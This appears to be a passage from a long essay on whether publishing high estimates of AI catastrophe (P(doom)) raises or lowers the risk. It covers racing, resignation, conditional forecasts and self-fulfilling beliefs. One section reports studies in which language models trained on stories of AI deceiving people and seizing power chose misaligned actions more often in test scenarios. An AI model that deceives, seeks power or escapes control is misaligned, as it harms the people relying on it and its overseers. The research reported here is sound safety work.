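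*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven messages in an experiment with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The message designed to provoke negative emotions raised the proportion of people who shared climate information on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other message. But none of the eleven increased the time people spent on a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several reduced it. If people respond to AI warnings in the same way, frightening estimates will spread widely but barely increase efforts to reduce the risk.

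The argument that high estimates of AI risk lead to resignation is still mostly theoretical. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend themselves by dismissing the message and clinging to their existing worldview. They also note that people rarely search online for "AI extinction", even after well-publicised warnings, and take this as a sign that extinction messages do not engage people. But the rarity of searches could just as well mean that few people had heard the warnings or found them convincing.

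A poll by a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI gives a little evidence against the idea that pessimism about AI leads to resignation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, around half of respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, yet 64% wanted an immediate pause. These shares total more than 100%, so some respondents must have wanted a pause even though they expected companies to press ahead. However, answering a poll takes little effort, and resignation would matter most among the researchers and officials who would otherwise be working on the problem.

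### Racing

A high P(doom) implies that AI will be powerful, and the prospect of that power may already have drawn people into building it. In a May 2015 email made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in advanced AI, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

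In *On Pessimization* (2025), Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses how people and movements can bring about the opposite of what they are trying to achieve, which he calls pessimization. People worried about AI are an obvious candidate for an example, because they are accused of helping to start the AI race. If the accusation is right, their decades of warnings raised the risk they were warning about.

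One reply is that Altman had reason to needle Yudkowsky, a prominent critic, and crediting him for OpenAI does that. More importantly, nobody knows what would have happened without the warnings. Computer chips and neural networks were improving during those years, and Google was already investing heavily, so others would probably have entered the field for the money. The warnings may have brought the race forward by a few years, or changed who took part, without causing it. They also prompted much of the research on how to control AI.

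The founders were also among the few people who believed the risk was high, when most others had not thought about the question. Altman's reasoning in 2015 depended on this, because it assumed that Google would go on regardless. The response function supposes that everyone believes the estimate, including Google. What happened after the founders became alarmed is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if their rivals were alarmed too. It is much better evidence about the period when belief is spreading and only some developers share it. The risk could rise during that period even if it would fall once everyone believed the estimate.

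A related complaint is that leaders give their rivals a reason to keep going when they say in public, as Bessent did of China, that those rivals will never slow down. The rivals' progress then seems to confirm the statement.

People who say this could reply that they are only describing their rivals accurately, and that a country that stopped in the hope that others would follow would be taking a gamble. But the events of September 2026 count against the idea that rivals' intentions are fixed. Four companies that had competed for years endorsed the same policy in a single day, and a developer that would stop if it expected the others to stop now has somewhat more reason to expect it. American voters are also less committed to winning than their government is. In the Politico poll, 43% would accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer, and 37% would rather take the risk to stay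 in the lead. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly under half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, against about 80% for keeping AI under human control. None of these polls included people in China.

### Forecasts as timetables and as training data

The details of a forecast can influence events, as can the size of the risk it estimates. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how companies might automate AI research and lose control of the result. Saffron Huang, who works at Anthropic, complained that the scenario makes frightening outcomes seem unavoidable, hides the points at which people could intervene, and so makes those outcomes more likely.

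The scenario has two endings, and in one of them the leading company slows down and humans stay in control. It therefore doesn't present disaster as inevitable, though readers may remember the other ending better. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it, but nobody has measured what any of its readers did as a result. Any investors who took it as a timetable, as chip makers did with Moore's law, needed to believe only that AI would be powerful, not that it would be dangerous.

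Text about AI doom may also affect how AI systems behave. Companies train language models on vast amounts of internet text, including stories and arguments about AI systems that deceive people and seize power. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (2025) that a model trained on such text may learn that AI systems behave this way, and then do so itself.

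In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AI systems behaving badly or well. They then tested the models in scenarios where the models could choose a misaligned action. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose such actions noticeably more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI had a larger effect, cutting the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and harmless weakened both effects but did not remove them.

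Of the ways talk of doom could raise the risk, this one has the best causal evidence. But the experiment used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and it tested only what they chose in written scenarios. Choosing a bad action in a test also doesn't show that a model could destroy humanity. The problem is fairly easy to fix, too. Developers can leave some of the text out of the training data or add more of the opposite kind, as Turner proposed, so people don't have to stop discussing the risk. The experiment suggests that adding text works well.

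The effect also depends more on what people write about AI than on what they believe. A model can pick up the pattern from a novel whose author thinks AI is harmless, but it would learn nothing from a high P(doom) that everyone believed and nobody wrote about. In practice, widespread belief would lead people to write a lot about the risk, so the effect still belongs in the response function, as a small increase in risk that developers can largely cancel.

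### Doom talk as marketing

Many people suspect that AI companies warn about their own products in order to sell them. According to a commentary on the website Flux, those who build AI and profit from it lead the calls to worry about extinction because discussing a hypothetical threat is much easier for them than dealing with the harm their products already do. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's White House adviser on AI, similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would suit it.

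Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested part of the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Overall, participants who read doom headlines did not worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In one experiment they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

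The speakers' motives are harder to test. Some may have a commercial interest, since warnings advertise the power of a product, and a rule that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. But commercial interest doesn't explain some speakers well. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to accuse it in public, and academics such as Bengio and Hinton do not sell AI models. Even for the companies, asking for strict limits on their main product would be an unusual sales strategy.

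In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. So distrust of the company leaders who warn about AI has not prevented alarm. It may even increase support for regulation, since people who distrust a company have more reason to want it supervised.

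Publishing a 95% estimate would achieve nothing if everyone dismissed it as marketing. But this would not change f(0.95), because the response function's input is the risk people believe in, not the published estimate.

### The slope at a very high estimate

The evidence on each way that belief or talk of doom could affect the risk looks like this:

| Response | Likely effect on the risk | Size, as far as anyone knows |
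|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Lowers it | Small changes in belief, broad support for safety standards, few binding limits |
| Resignation | Raises it | Fear appeals rarely backfire in health; untested for AI |
| Racing | Raises it while belief is partial | Possibly large; rests on founders' accounts and disputed history |
| Forecasts used as timetables | Probably raises it | Unmeasured |
| Doom stories in training data | Raises it | Clear in small models; developers can reduce it |
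| Distrust of the speaker | Makes announcements less effective | Distrust is widespread; its effect is unmeasured |

No study has observed universal or near-universal belief in a high risk. The experiments change the minds of a few people at a time, while most people around them think as they did before. A minister who privately came to believe in a 95% risk today would have to persuade or defeat opponents who did not. If everyone believed it, those opponents would be on the minister's side, and each government would know that its rivals were frightened too. That would remove several of the reasons why concern has led to so little binding action so far, but a ban would still be difficult to design and enforce.

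Racing could do the most to reverse the slope, but it should also weaken the most as belief becomes universal, because it depends so much on expecting others to carry on. Resignation might grow stronger. At 10% people can tell themselves that the problem is manageable, but at 95% they may conclude that it is too late. No experiment has tried to persuade people of a figure that high and then observed their behaviour. On balance, the evidence is a modest reason to think that f(0.95) is below 0.95, but it is almost no help in deciding whether it is 0.9 or 0.2.

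## Warnings, forecasts and conditional probabilities

Nobody knows how much a frightened public would reduce the risk, so a forecaster who publishes a P(doom) has to either guess at the public's response or leave it out of the estimate.

Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* distinguishes pure predictions, which state what the speaker would bet on, from warnings, which state what the speaker thinks will happen unless people take suitable action. "AI will probably kill everyone" could be either, and Schubert thinks people often switch between the two without noticing. If listeners take a warning for a prediction, it will seem too pessimistic, because it leaves out whatever people do to prevent the disaster.

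### Sleepwalk bias

This confusion is one of two causes that Schubert suggests for sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underrate how hard people will work to avert a disaster. The other is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interfere with it. For example, it is easy to extend a graph of AI progress by three years, but forecasting how governments will react during those years also requires thinking about elections, lobbying and China. Schubert's examples go back to Marx, who predicted that the ruling classes would fail to act in time to avert a revolution.

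A commenter replied with examples of disasters that somebody should surely have prevented. Hitler's generals did not talk him out of invading the Soviet Union while Germany was still fighting Britain. The Titanic took more than two and a half hours to sink, but the crew did not fill the lifeboats. Before the financial crisis of 2008, a trader could take reckless risks, believing that the monetary authorities had solved recessions.

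Schubert answered that such cases show an opposite bias only if observers had wrongly expected people to act. The trader's case best meets this condition, because relying on the authorities encouraged the risk-taking that caused the crisis. AI companies could make the same mistake if each took fewer precautions because it expected governments to step in.

Another commenter cited the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law of slow-moving disasters", which says that humanity always finds a way to avoid slow disasters it can see coming. Adams's examples include famine, nuclear war and the end of oil. Schubert's own claim is weaker, since it allows that people sometimes do sleepwalk. Other readers doubted Adams's examples. One asked how many of these disasters had really been coming. Another pointed out that Thomas Malthus, whom Adams credits with predicting that the world would run out of food, had said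 only that this would happen if population grew without limit, which he did not think inevitable. Many people now remember this conditional claim as a failed prediction. A P(doom) that meant "if we carry on" could easily be misremembered in the same way.

In a later addition to the post, Schubert suggests that forecasters do not distinguish enough between dangers people will probably react to and dangers they will not. If so, forecasters expect too little action against slow, visible threats and too much against fast or hidden ones. It is unclear which error is more likely for AI, because the most capable systems may operate inside companies, where outsiders see little of what they do. Schubert therefore recommends modelling the likely response to each risk separately, and warns that working less on existential risk because of the bias would be dangerous.

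### Three numbers in place of one

The usual remedy is to replace a single P(doom) with three estimates: the risk without a response, the risk with one, and the chance that a response happens. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 80% without a response and 10% with one, and sees a 30% chance of a response. The overall P(doom) is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%.

The table adds two other forecasters.

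| Forecaster | Risk without a response | Risk with a response | Chance of a response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 30% | 59% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 90% | 17% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 10% | 59% |

A and B agree entirely about the danger and how much a response would help. Their totals are 42 points apart only because B is more confident that people will act. A and C publish the same total, but A thinks a response would save humanity in most cases, while C thinks it would hardly matter. Someone who saw only the last column would probably think that A and C agree and that B is an optimist.

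*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional estimates for this reason, and suggests that unstated conditions explain part of the huge gap between the estimates of people who have all thought a lot about AI risk. One of its readers would interpret many plain predictions as "default trajectory" predictions, which describe the course events are on now. This reading is charitable, but it doesn't fit a forecaster like B, whose 17% describes something else.

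Climate scientists already publish conditional forecasts. The philosophy paper *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) discusses a chart from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that shows several paths warming could take this century, depending on which policies governments commit to. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy attributes half of the uncertainty about warming by 2100 to uncertainty about what people will do to cut emissions. Uncertainty about what people will do to reduce the risk from AI could account for an equally large share of the uncertainty about that risk.

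Splitting the estimate into three adds no evidence. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom) with a 1662 calculation by the merchant John Graunt, who used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in London would die before age six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. No such records exist for AI, so the three numbers are as much a matter of judgement as the one they replace. But a reader can now reject one of them and keep the other two.

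### Whether to stop quoting P(doom)

Yudkowsky is well known for a very high estimate, but he wishes people would stop exchanging such numbers. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his reasons. He argues that a useful estimate has to be conditional on what people do, that two people with the same number may have very different ideas about how events will unfold, and that most people have never practised putting accurate probabilities on their beliefs. He also complains that the number serves socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for "the minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction.

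That question can make a disagreement more concrete. One reader of the post recalled an argument about the value of free speech that was fruitless until the two sides described the rules they wanted for social media, and then they agreed. But other readers found the question as unclear as P(doom). They asked whose policy it meant, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 10%, 1% or nothing. One compared it to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for fifty years. Nobody could have guaranteed that any policy would work, though many people could have said which ones made peace more likely.

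A separate complaint is that P(doom) is fatalistic. A critic who argued this in 2026 compares it to a marriage in which one partner tells the other that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. The other hears a lack of commitment and replies with 14%, and the exchange helps to end the marriage. They would have done better to ask whether they both still wanted to be married. The critic has also met people who give a low P(doom) because they think AI is so obviously dangerous that humanity will slow down. Their low number can be read as a sign that there is little to worry about, when they believe the opposite. The critic sees no paradox as long as people state the condition, which is that things will go well if humanity is cautious.

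The point about low numbers is right, and forecaster B is an example. The charge of fatalism is more convincing against governments than against most individuals, who can change the total so little that they may as well treat it as given. (Whether anyone can sensibly put a probability on their own decisions is a harder question.)

Others defend giving a single number. One person who replied to Yudkowsky's thread mostly works with conditional estimates, but wrote that it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate when discussing an AI takeover. A single number can also quickly reveal large disagreements. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated Dean Ball, he gave a P(doom) above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%. The host thought this difference explained most of their disagreement about policy.

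Different guesses about whether people will respond could hardly explain a gap that wide. A person's overall estimate must lie between their estimates of the risk with a response and without one. Tegmark and Ball could therefore share both conditional estimates only if they agreed that a response would cut the risk from above 90% to below 0.1%, and Tegmark was nearly certain that there would be no response while Ball was nearly certain that there would be one. They almost certainly disagree about the technology itself. But if one person says 17% and another 59%, we can't tell what they disagree about without asking for their conditional estimates.

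Nanda once declined to give an interviewer any number, arguing that asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are, but gave a figure of at least 10% in September 2026. The reasonable compromise is to give the total if asked, followed immediately by the three estimates behind it.

### Which response, and when it comes

The remedy works only if everyone knows what counts as a response. Suppose the 30% chance of a response is made up of a 10% chance of a halt with inspectors in data centres and a 20% chance of voluntary promises by companies. If the halt would leave a 10% risk and the promises a 60% risk, the average risk with a response is 43%, and the total is 69% instead of 59%. A conditional estimate should therefore specify who acts, what they forbid and how they check that others comply. "If governments sign a treaty" is too vague, because it includes treaties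 that nobody obeys.

A forecast can also depend on a condition that will never be met. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggests asking separately for the risk if somebody builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. A reader objected that developers will use whatever techniques exist when they build it, so the answer could greatly overstate the danger. The reader added that people would quote the answer as a forecast of the current course anyway.

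Institutions tend to respond to shocks and not to forecasts alone, as *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues from the case of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans already knew about Soviet advances in science, but they stayed complacent until the launch in 1957. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled. If governments treat AI the same way, they will mostly respond after it has turned out to be dangerous.

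The risk in the cases where governments respond is then different from the risk if they simply decided to respond. People in hospital are more likely to die this month than people at home, but this does not mean that going to hospital is a mistake. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that governments will see warning signs mainly if it is hard:

| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control |
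|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments respond | 80% | 10% |
| Risk if they respond | 30% | 2% |
| Risk if they do not | 90% | 10% |

A response greatly lowers the risk in both columns. Yet the overall risk is 27% given that governments respond and 25% given that they do not. The response looks useless because eight out of nine responses come when AI is hard to control. If governments responded regardless of the signs, the risk would be 16%, and if they never responded, it would be 50%.

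A minister deciding whether to act needs the 16% and the 50%, while a forecaster calculating the total risk needs the 27% and the 25%, which combine to give about 26%. Using the minister's figures for the total would wrongly give 35%. "The risk with a halt" is therefore ambiguous even among people who agree exactly on what a halt is, and a forecaster should say whether it means "if we halted now" or "if it turns out that we halt".

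### The number that still moves

Conditional estimates of risk depend much less on what people believe than estimates of the total risk do. If the risk without a halt is 80%, it will stay close to 80% however many people believe that figure, because their belief mainly makes a halt more likely. The risk without a halt could still change a little, since frightened companies might improve their precautions without halting, or race harder.

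The chance of a response depends directly on what people believe. Suppose that forecaster A's conditional estimates are right and that the chance of a response is always half the total risk everyone believes in. If everyone believes the risk is 90%, the chance of a response is 45% and the actual risk is 48.5%. If everyone believes it is about 59%, the chance of a response is about 30% and the actual risk is also about 59%, so A's three numbers can still hold once they are public.

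The three estimates may not stay consistent if A publishes them all. People who learn that a response would cut the risk from 80% to 10% may support one more strongly than people who hear only "59%". If this doubled the chance of a response to 60%, the total risk would fall to 38%, 21 points below A's published total.

The critic is therefore only partly right that stating the condition removes the paradox. Publishing the forecast doesn't undermine the two conditional estimates, but it can still undermine the estimate of how likely a response is. Stating the condition is still an improvement, because the conditional estimates matter most to a government deciding what to do. A forecaster could publish only those two, much as the IPCC's chart gives a path for each policy, but the public would then not learn how likely the disaster is.

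### The pull towards overstatement

A forecast that is easy to interpret may still not motivate anyone to act. If Schubert is right that a flat prediction motivates people more than a warning, they will respond more to "59%" than to "80% if nobody acts", because the 59% already includes what other people will probably do.

Forecaster A can honestly say "59%", so Schubert's argument does not in itself justify exaggeration. The temptation to exaggerate is greater for forecaster B, who sincerely believes 17%. B may worry that such a low figure will discourage the response it depends on, and want to say "80%" without stating the condition. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that something like this may happen in climate science, where experts often sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers.

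Exaggeration can also seem useful in private conversation. The LessWrong user thebigmuscle imagines someone with a P(doom) of 10% whose friend is at 1%. Claiming to be at 20% might bring the friend closer to 10%. If the friend averages the two figures, the exaggerated claim would move them to 10.5%, while an honest answer would move them only to 5.5%.

Another user replied that the friend has the same reason to claim 0.1%, and that the user's own colleagues press people to report lower numbers. Coxon's claim about executives who try to sound sensible also suggests pressure to report lower numbers. If both sides exaggerate and both know it, neither gains anything, and listeners will assume that an honest person who says 10% means less.

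### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known defence of prophets whose prophecies fail. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that people prophesy doom to avert it. He thought mocking them later, when things turned out less badly, would be deeply unjust, because "to have been wrong may have been their merit."

Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains the theory behind this remark. Jonas was mainly concerned with slow ecological disaster. People readily fear a nuclear war that might kill them, but they feel little about harm to generations they will never meet. Jonas thought they had a duty to imagine such harm and let it frighten them, partly because people discover what they value by imagining its loss. He also thought that, because the stakes are so high and prediction is so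 unreliable, they should give prophecies of doom priority over prophecies of bliss. He based this rule on the ethical principle that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

The rule is about which forecasts to act on, and it does not require forecasters to announce a credence they do not hold. A minister could believe that the risk was only 5% and still follow the rule by treating a 5% chance of extinction as unacceptable.

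Jonas considered that if people would not give up their wasteful habits voluntarily, governments might one day need what Plato called a noble lie, a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. He called this a dangerous game of mass deception, and hoped it would be unnecessary because "the grim truth can also inspire". Dinneen thinks the passage is itself a warning, and that Jonas described the lies and tyranny an ecological crisis might make necessary because he wanted to persuade people to change while they could still choose freely. The philosopher Marianna Gensabella Furnari, whom Dinneen cites, thinks the noble lie contradicts its own purpose, since Jonas wanted people to take responsibility, which they can do only if nobody forces them to.

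### Dupuy's prophet

Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, concludes from Jonas that prophets of doom who want to be effective have to be false prophets, because they must announce a future that they know will not happen once they have announced it. Ordinary warnings avoid this problem because, unlike prophecies, they are not claims about what will actually happen. The French traffic service Bison Futé, for example, tells drivers how bad the roads would be if nobody changed their plans. *Diabolical Diagramming* reports Dupuy's reading of the Bible, in which Jonah ran away instead of prophesying the destruction of Nineveh because he foresaw that the people would repent, God would spare them, and the prophecy would then be false.

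Dupuy wants more than a traffic warning because he thinks people can know all the facts about a disaster and still not believe in it while it seems only possible. *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* illustrates this with the philosopher Günther Anders's version of the Noah story. After years of warnings that nobody took seriously, Noah puts on mourning clothes and tells a crowd that many people have died. When they ask who died and when, he says that they are the dead, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, "so that it may become false".

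Dupuy wants to keep the force of Noah's announcement without making the prophet a liar. The prophet should look for a future that people will bring about by reacting to the prophecy, which Dupuy calls an endogenous fixed point. This is the same idea as an estimate that stays correct when everyone believes it. But Dupuy's prophet also uses a ruse. After working out how people will react, the prophet speaks as if the future did not depend on anyone's actions. Dupuy says the ruse works best when the audience does not know about it.

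A prophecy of certain doom undermines itself, while a prophecy of certain safety makes people careless. To avoid both problems, Dupuy proposes announcing a future in which the disaster both happens and does not, like a near miss. He suggests that the repeated close calls of the Cold War may have protected the world by keeping people from getting used to the danger. He says the disaster should have as little weight as possible in the announced future, but denies that this weight is a probability, because probabilities apply to alternatives and a fixed future has none.

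An ordinary probability would serve the same purpose more simply. In the earlier example where f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, a forecaster could announce a 40% risk, explain openly how the figure accounts for people's reaction, and still be right if everyone believed it. The announcement would leave room for both fear and hope. It would lack the certainty of Noah's announcement, but Dupuy thinks such certainty can be harmful. He attacks the French "collapsologists", who expect industrial civilisation to break down, for presenting this as certain. One of them, Yves Cochet, gave a date of around 2030 and wrote that people could now change the course of events only marginally. In Dupuy's view, such statements discourage people from acting and so make the collapse more likely. Some collapsologists attribute to him the idea that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they are certain it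 will come, but he rejects this as absurd.

*Diabolical Diagramming* raises the practical objection that Dupuy's scheme requires people to coordinate around the same picture of the future. Companies that profit from fossil fuels have little reason to take part, and people who realise this may become discouraged. The paper also reports that Dupuy wants a theory of time to be consistent and useful for the problem, but does not require it to be true. That standard would be hard to apply to a P(doom), because a false number stops being useful once people learn that the speaker does not believe it.

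### Sincerity and lost trust

A person who announces a P(doom) is telling others how likely they think doom is. Someone who believes 20% and says 95% is lying, even if the lie helps to prevent a disaster. They are also making other people's decisions for them, and may lack the expertise to do so. For example, a government that believed the 95% figure might reasonably enforce a halt to AI development by threatening war against any country that broke it, when at 20% it might have thought war too great a danger and chosen something milder.

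Defenders of overstatement can reply that survival matters more than sincerity, and that nobody would blame a person who lied to get a crowd out of a burning building. But that person only has to convince the crowd once, and the crowd will see the flames within minutes. People who warn about AI have to convince the same audience for years, often without visible evidence.

The lie would also be hard to keep secret. Forecasters discuss their estimates with colleagues, and courts sometimes publish their emails, as happened with Altman's emails to Musk. Once listeners suspect exaggeration, they discount everyone's estimates. Suppose half of the people who announce an 80% risk believe it, while the rest believe the risk is 10%. A listener who knows this but cannot tell the two groups apart should treat an announced 80% as 45%, so the honest half lose much of their influence.

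Even honest warnings can reduce trust in later ones. A Project Syndicate article on failed doomsday prophecies is sceptical of the Y2K scare, which it estimates cost the United States alone $300 billion, and mentions new warnings that some software will fail in 2038. Readers who think the first alarm was false may ignore the second, although programmers' repairs may be why so little went wrong in 2000. A forecaster who had warned of failures "if nobody fixes the software" could at least point to the repairs, and would have a much stronger defence than one who had knowingly left out the condition.

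Overstating the risk has these drawbacks, and its benefit is unknown because nobody has tested whether people who believed the risk was 95% would do more than people who believed it was 59%. Even 59% is far higher than the risk people accept from any other technology.

Forecasters can make their audience feel the danger without changing the probability they give. Jonas thought that Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* could help people see what they had to lose, although it gives no probability. Similarly, forecaster A could describe in detail how a catastrophe might unfold, and then say that the chance of something like it is 59%.

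## What to believe when belief changes the odds

Before forecasters publish a P(doom), they have to decide what they believe themselves. Normally they would follow the evidence, but if a belief affects the event it is about, the evidence depends partly on which belief they settle on. It may then support several different beliefs or none.

### Beliefs that count against themselves

Philosophers call someone an anti-expert about a claim if the claim is true exactly when that person does not believe it. Roy Sorensen discussed such people in the 1980s. In a standard example, a neurologist has tested a device that makes people believe their brain is in a certain state exactly when it is not. The neurologist then puts the device on. If they conclude that their own brain is in that state, they have excellent evidence that it isn't, and if they change their mind, they have equally good evidence that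 it is.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish anti-reliable people, who tend to get things wrong, from merely unreliable ones. A driver whose sense of direction is right half the time should ignore it, but one whose sense of direction is wrong nine times out of ten can use it by turning the other way. This correction works only on a first impression. Suppose someone has made every correction they can, is still 95% sure of doom, and knows this about themselves. They are wrong only if doom does not happen, and they give that a 5% chance, so they cannot also think they are probably wrong. Egan and Elga prove similar limits on how far people can reasonably consider themselves mistaken about a subject. They conclude that the only stable response for someone who learns that they are anti-reliable is to suspend judgement.

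Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that admitting to anti-expertise can make real people, who aren't ideally rational, more rational. For example, an amateur investor who notices that their confident picks nearly always lose could sensibly admit it while still finding today's pick convincing.

Being nearly certain of doom doesn't make someone an anti-expert. That belief might be false if everyone held it, but most people don't, and one more believer makes almost no difference to what governments and companies do. Earlier prophecies of doom that failed don't make the believer an anti-expert either. At most they suggest unreliability, which is a reason to be less confident, not to expect the opposite.

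Humanity as a whole comes closer to being an anti-expert. If people could believe only "doom" or "no doom", they might be wrong whichever they all believed. They can avoid this by giving doom an intermediate probability, which need not be 50%. In the earlier example where alarm steadily lowers the risk, the stable belief is 40%.

### Choosing credences for their accuracy

In epistemic decision theory, philosophers evaluate credences like investments whose payoff is accuracy. A common measure is squared error. A credence of 0.7 in an event has an error of 0.3², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. This works well for eclipses and other events that beliefs do not affect. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a series of cases in which beliefs affect the events they are about.

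In one example, Alice hopes for a promotion. Her insecure boss prefers people who doubt themselves, and Alice cannot hide what she thinks, so if her credence in being promoted is x, her chance is 1 − x. At a credence of 90%, her chance is only 10% and her expected squared error is 0.73. At 50%, her chance is also 50% and the error is 0.25, the lowest possible. This is also the only credence that equals her chance of being promoted.

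In another case, someone is about to leap across a chasm, and their chance of success equals their confidence. Any credence they adopt is then correct, but the expected error is zero only at 0 and 1. So someone who cared only about accuracy would be as happy to be certain of falling as to be certain of getting across.

The same indifference could be disastrous. In the earlier example where very bleak forecasts make people give up, beliefs of 33%, 67% and 90% are each correct if everyone holds them. The expected squared error is about 0.22 at 33% and at 67%, but only 0.09 at 90%, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A public that wanted only to be accurate should therefore prefer to believe the risk is 90%, and that shared belief would make the risk 90%.

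In Greaves's most troubling case, Emily is out walking and can plainly see a child on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the child on the grass is there, each of the ten will come out with a probability of one half. If she is certain that the child is not there, all ten will come out. If she believes what she sees, her expected total error is 2.5, because she can do no better than a credence of one half about each of the ten. If she denies it, she is completely wrong about one child and exactly right about ten, for a total error of 1. The undated *Counterfactualism Handout* calls such offers "epistemic bribes", in which a person gains enough true beliefs by accepting an obvious falsehood. People would be taking such a bribe if they denied that AI was dangerous in order to predict elections and markets more accurately, which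 is easier when nobody is alarmed.

Michael Caie argued in the same year that people can sometimes gain accuracy by breaking the rules of probability. One example is the sentence "Your credence in this sentence is below one half", which is true if your credence is below one half and false otherwise. The best you can do within the rules is to give the sentence and its negation 0.5 each. The sentence is then false, and the two squared errors add up to 0.5. Raising your credence in the negation to 1 lowers the total to 0.25, but it breaks the rules because the two credences then add up to 1.5.

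The imaginary treaty that imposes a halt when the accepted risk reaches 50% has the same structure. If the public put the chance of doom at 50%, it would trigger the halt, which would cut the risk to 10%. The public could then improve its accuracy by putting the chance of survival at 90% while still putting doom at 50%. Anyone who bet at those odds would pay £140 for a pair of bets that together return £100 whichever happens.

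One reply is that these cases misuse the idea of accuracy. James Joyce, who helped develop the accuracy approach, argues that accuracy is a standard for judging how well credences fit the world, not something to increase by changing the world. On this view Emily should believe what she sees, whatever the other children do. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, argue that philosophers have confused two projects that both go by the name of epistemic decision theory. Philosophers almost always assume that a person with reasonable credences should expect them to be at least as accurate as any others. Blackwell and Drucker show that this assumption cannot be true if people choose credences for their effects.

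Joyce's reply is convincing about Emily, who can see the child in front of her. It helps less with Alice or the jumper, because their evidence includes their own beliefs. If Alice has a credence of 30% and knows it, she knows that her chance is 70%, so her evidence doesn't support 30%. Her credence still has to stay correct once she holds it. The jumper's evidence supports whatever the jumper believes, and neither accuracy nor evidence gives a sensible reason to prefer one credence to another.

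### Choosing among beliefs that would all be true

In *FixDT*, Demski (2023) describes fixed-point decision theory, which supplies such a reason. It covers situations like the one in the Harry Potter novels, where passengers can walk through a station wall to their platform only if they believe they can.

Demski's reasoner starts with a function, rather than with probabilities as an ordinary reasoner does. For each set of probabilities the reasoner might adopt, the function gives the probabilities that would then be correct. This is the response function again, but for one reasoner and for every claim at once. Under the epistemic constraint, the reasoner may adopt only a fixed point, so that its beliefs don't refute themselves. Under the instrumental constraint, it must adopt the fixed point that leads to the best results.

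The jumper should therefore be certain of getting across, and a public that could choose between believing 33%, 67% and 90% should believe 33%. That isn't wishful thinking, as believing 5% would be, since the actual risk in that example would then be 56%. *On decision-prediction fixed points* makes a similar point about self-confidence. People who think they are competent may work at improving and become competent, while those who think they are incompetent may not bother. Either belief can be both true and rational.

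Demski also tries to do without a separate category of actions. If a robot's motor runs whenever the robot is confident that it will, the robot can start the motor by coming to believe that it is about to start. On this view, a person's fingers type what the person expects them to type, and troops go where their general expects them to go. Choosing a fixed point is then the same as choosing an action. For humanity, settling on a low P(doom) because everyone will halt would be the same as deciding to halt.

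Demski requires the function to be continuous to guarantee a fixed point, and defends this by treating continuity as a limit on what the reasoner can know about itself. A public has this limit too, since nobody could tell from opinion polls whether average belief in doom was 49.9% or 50.1%.

Demski is pessimistic about whether a reasoner could learn which fixed points exist. Suppose the public believes the risk is 90% and has given up. Under one theory, 33% would also be a correct belief if everyone held it, while under another, any such optimism would return to 90%. Both theories predict a 90% risk as long as the public believes in a 90% risk, so nothing it observes while it holds that belief can show which theory is wrong. To test them, the public would first have to believe something else, but under the epistemic constraint, it can't adopt a belief that it thinks would refute itself.

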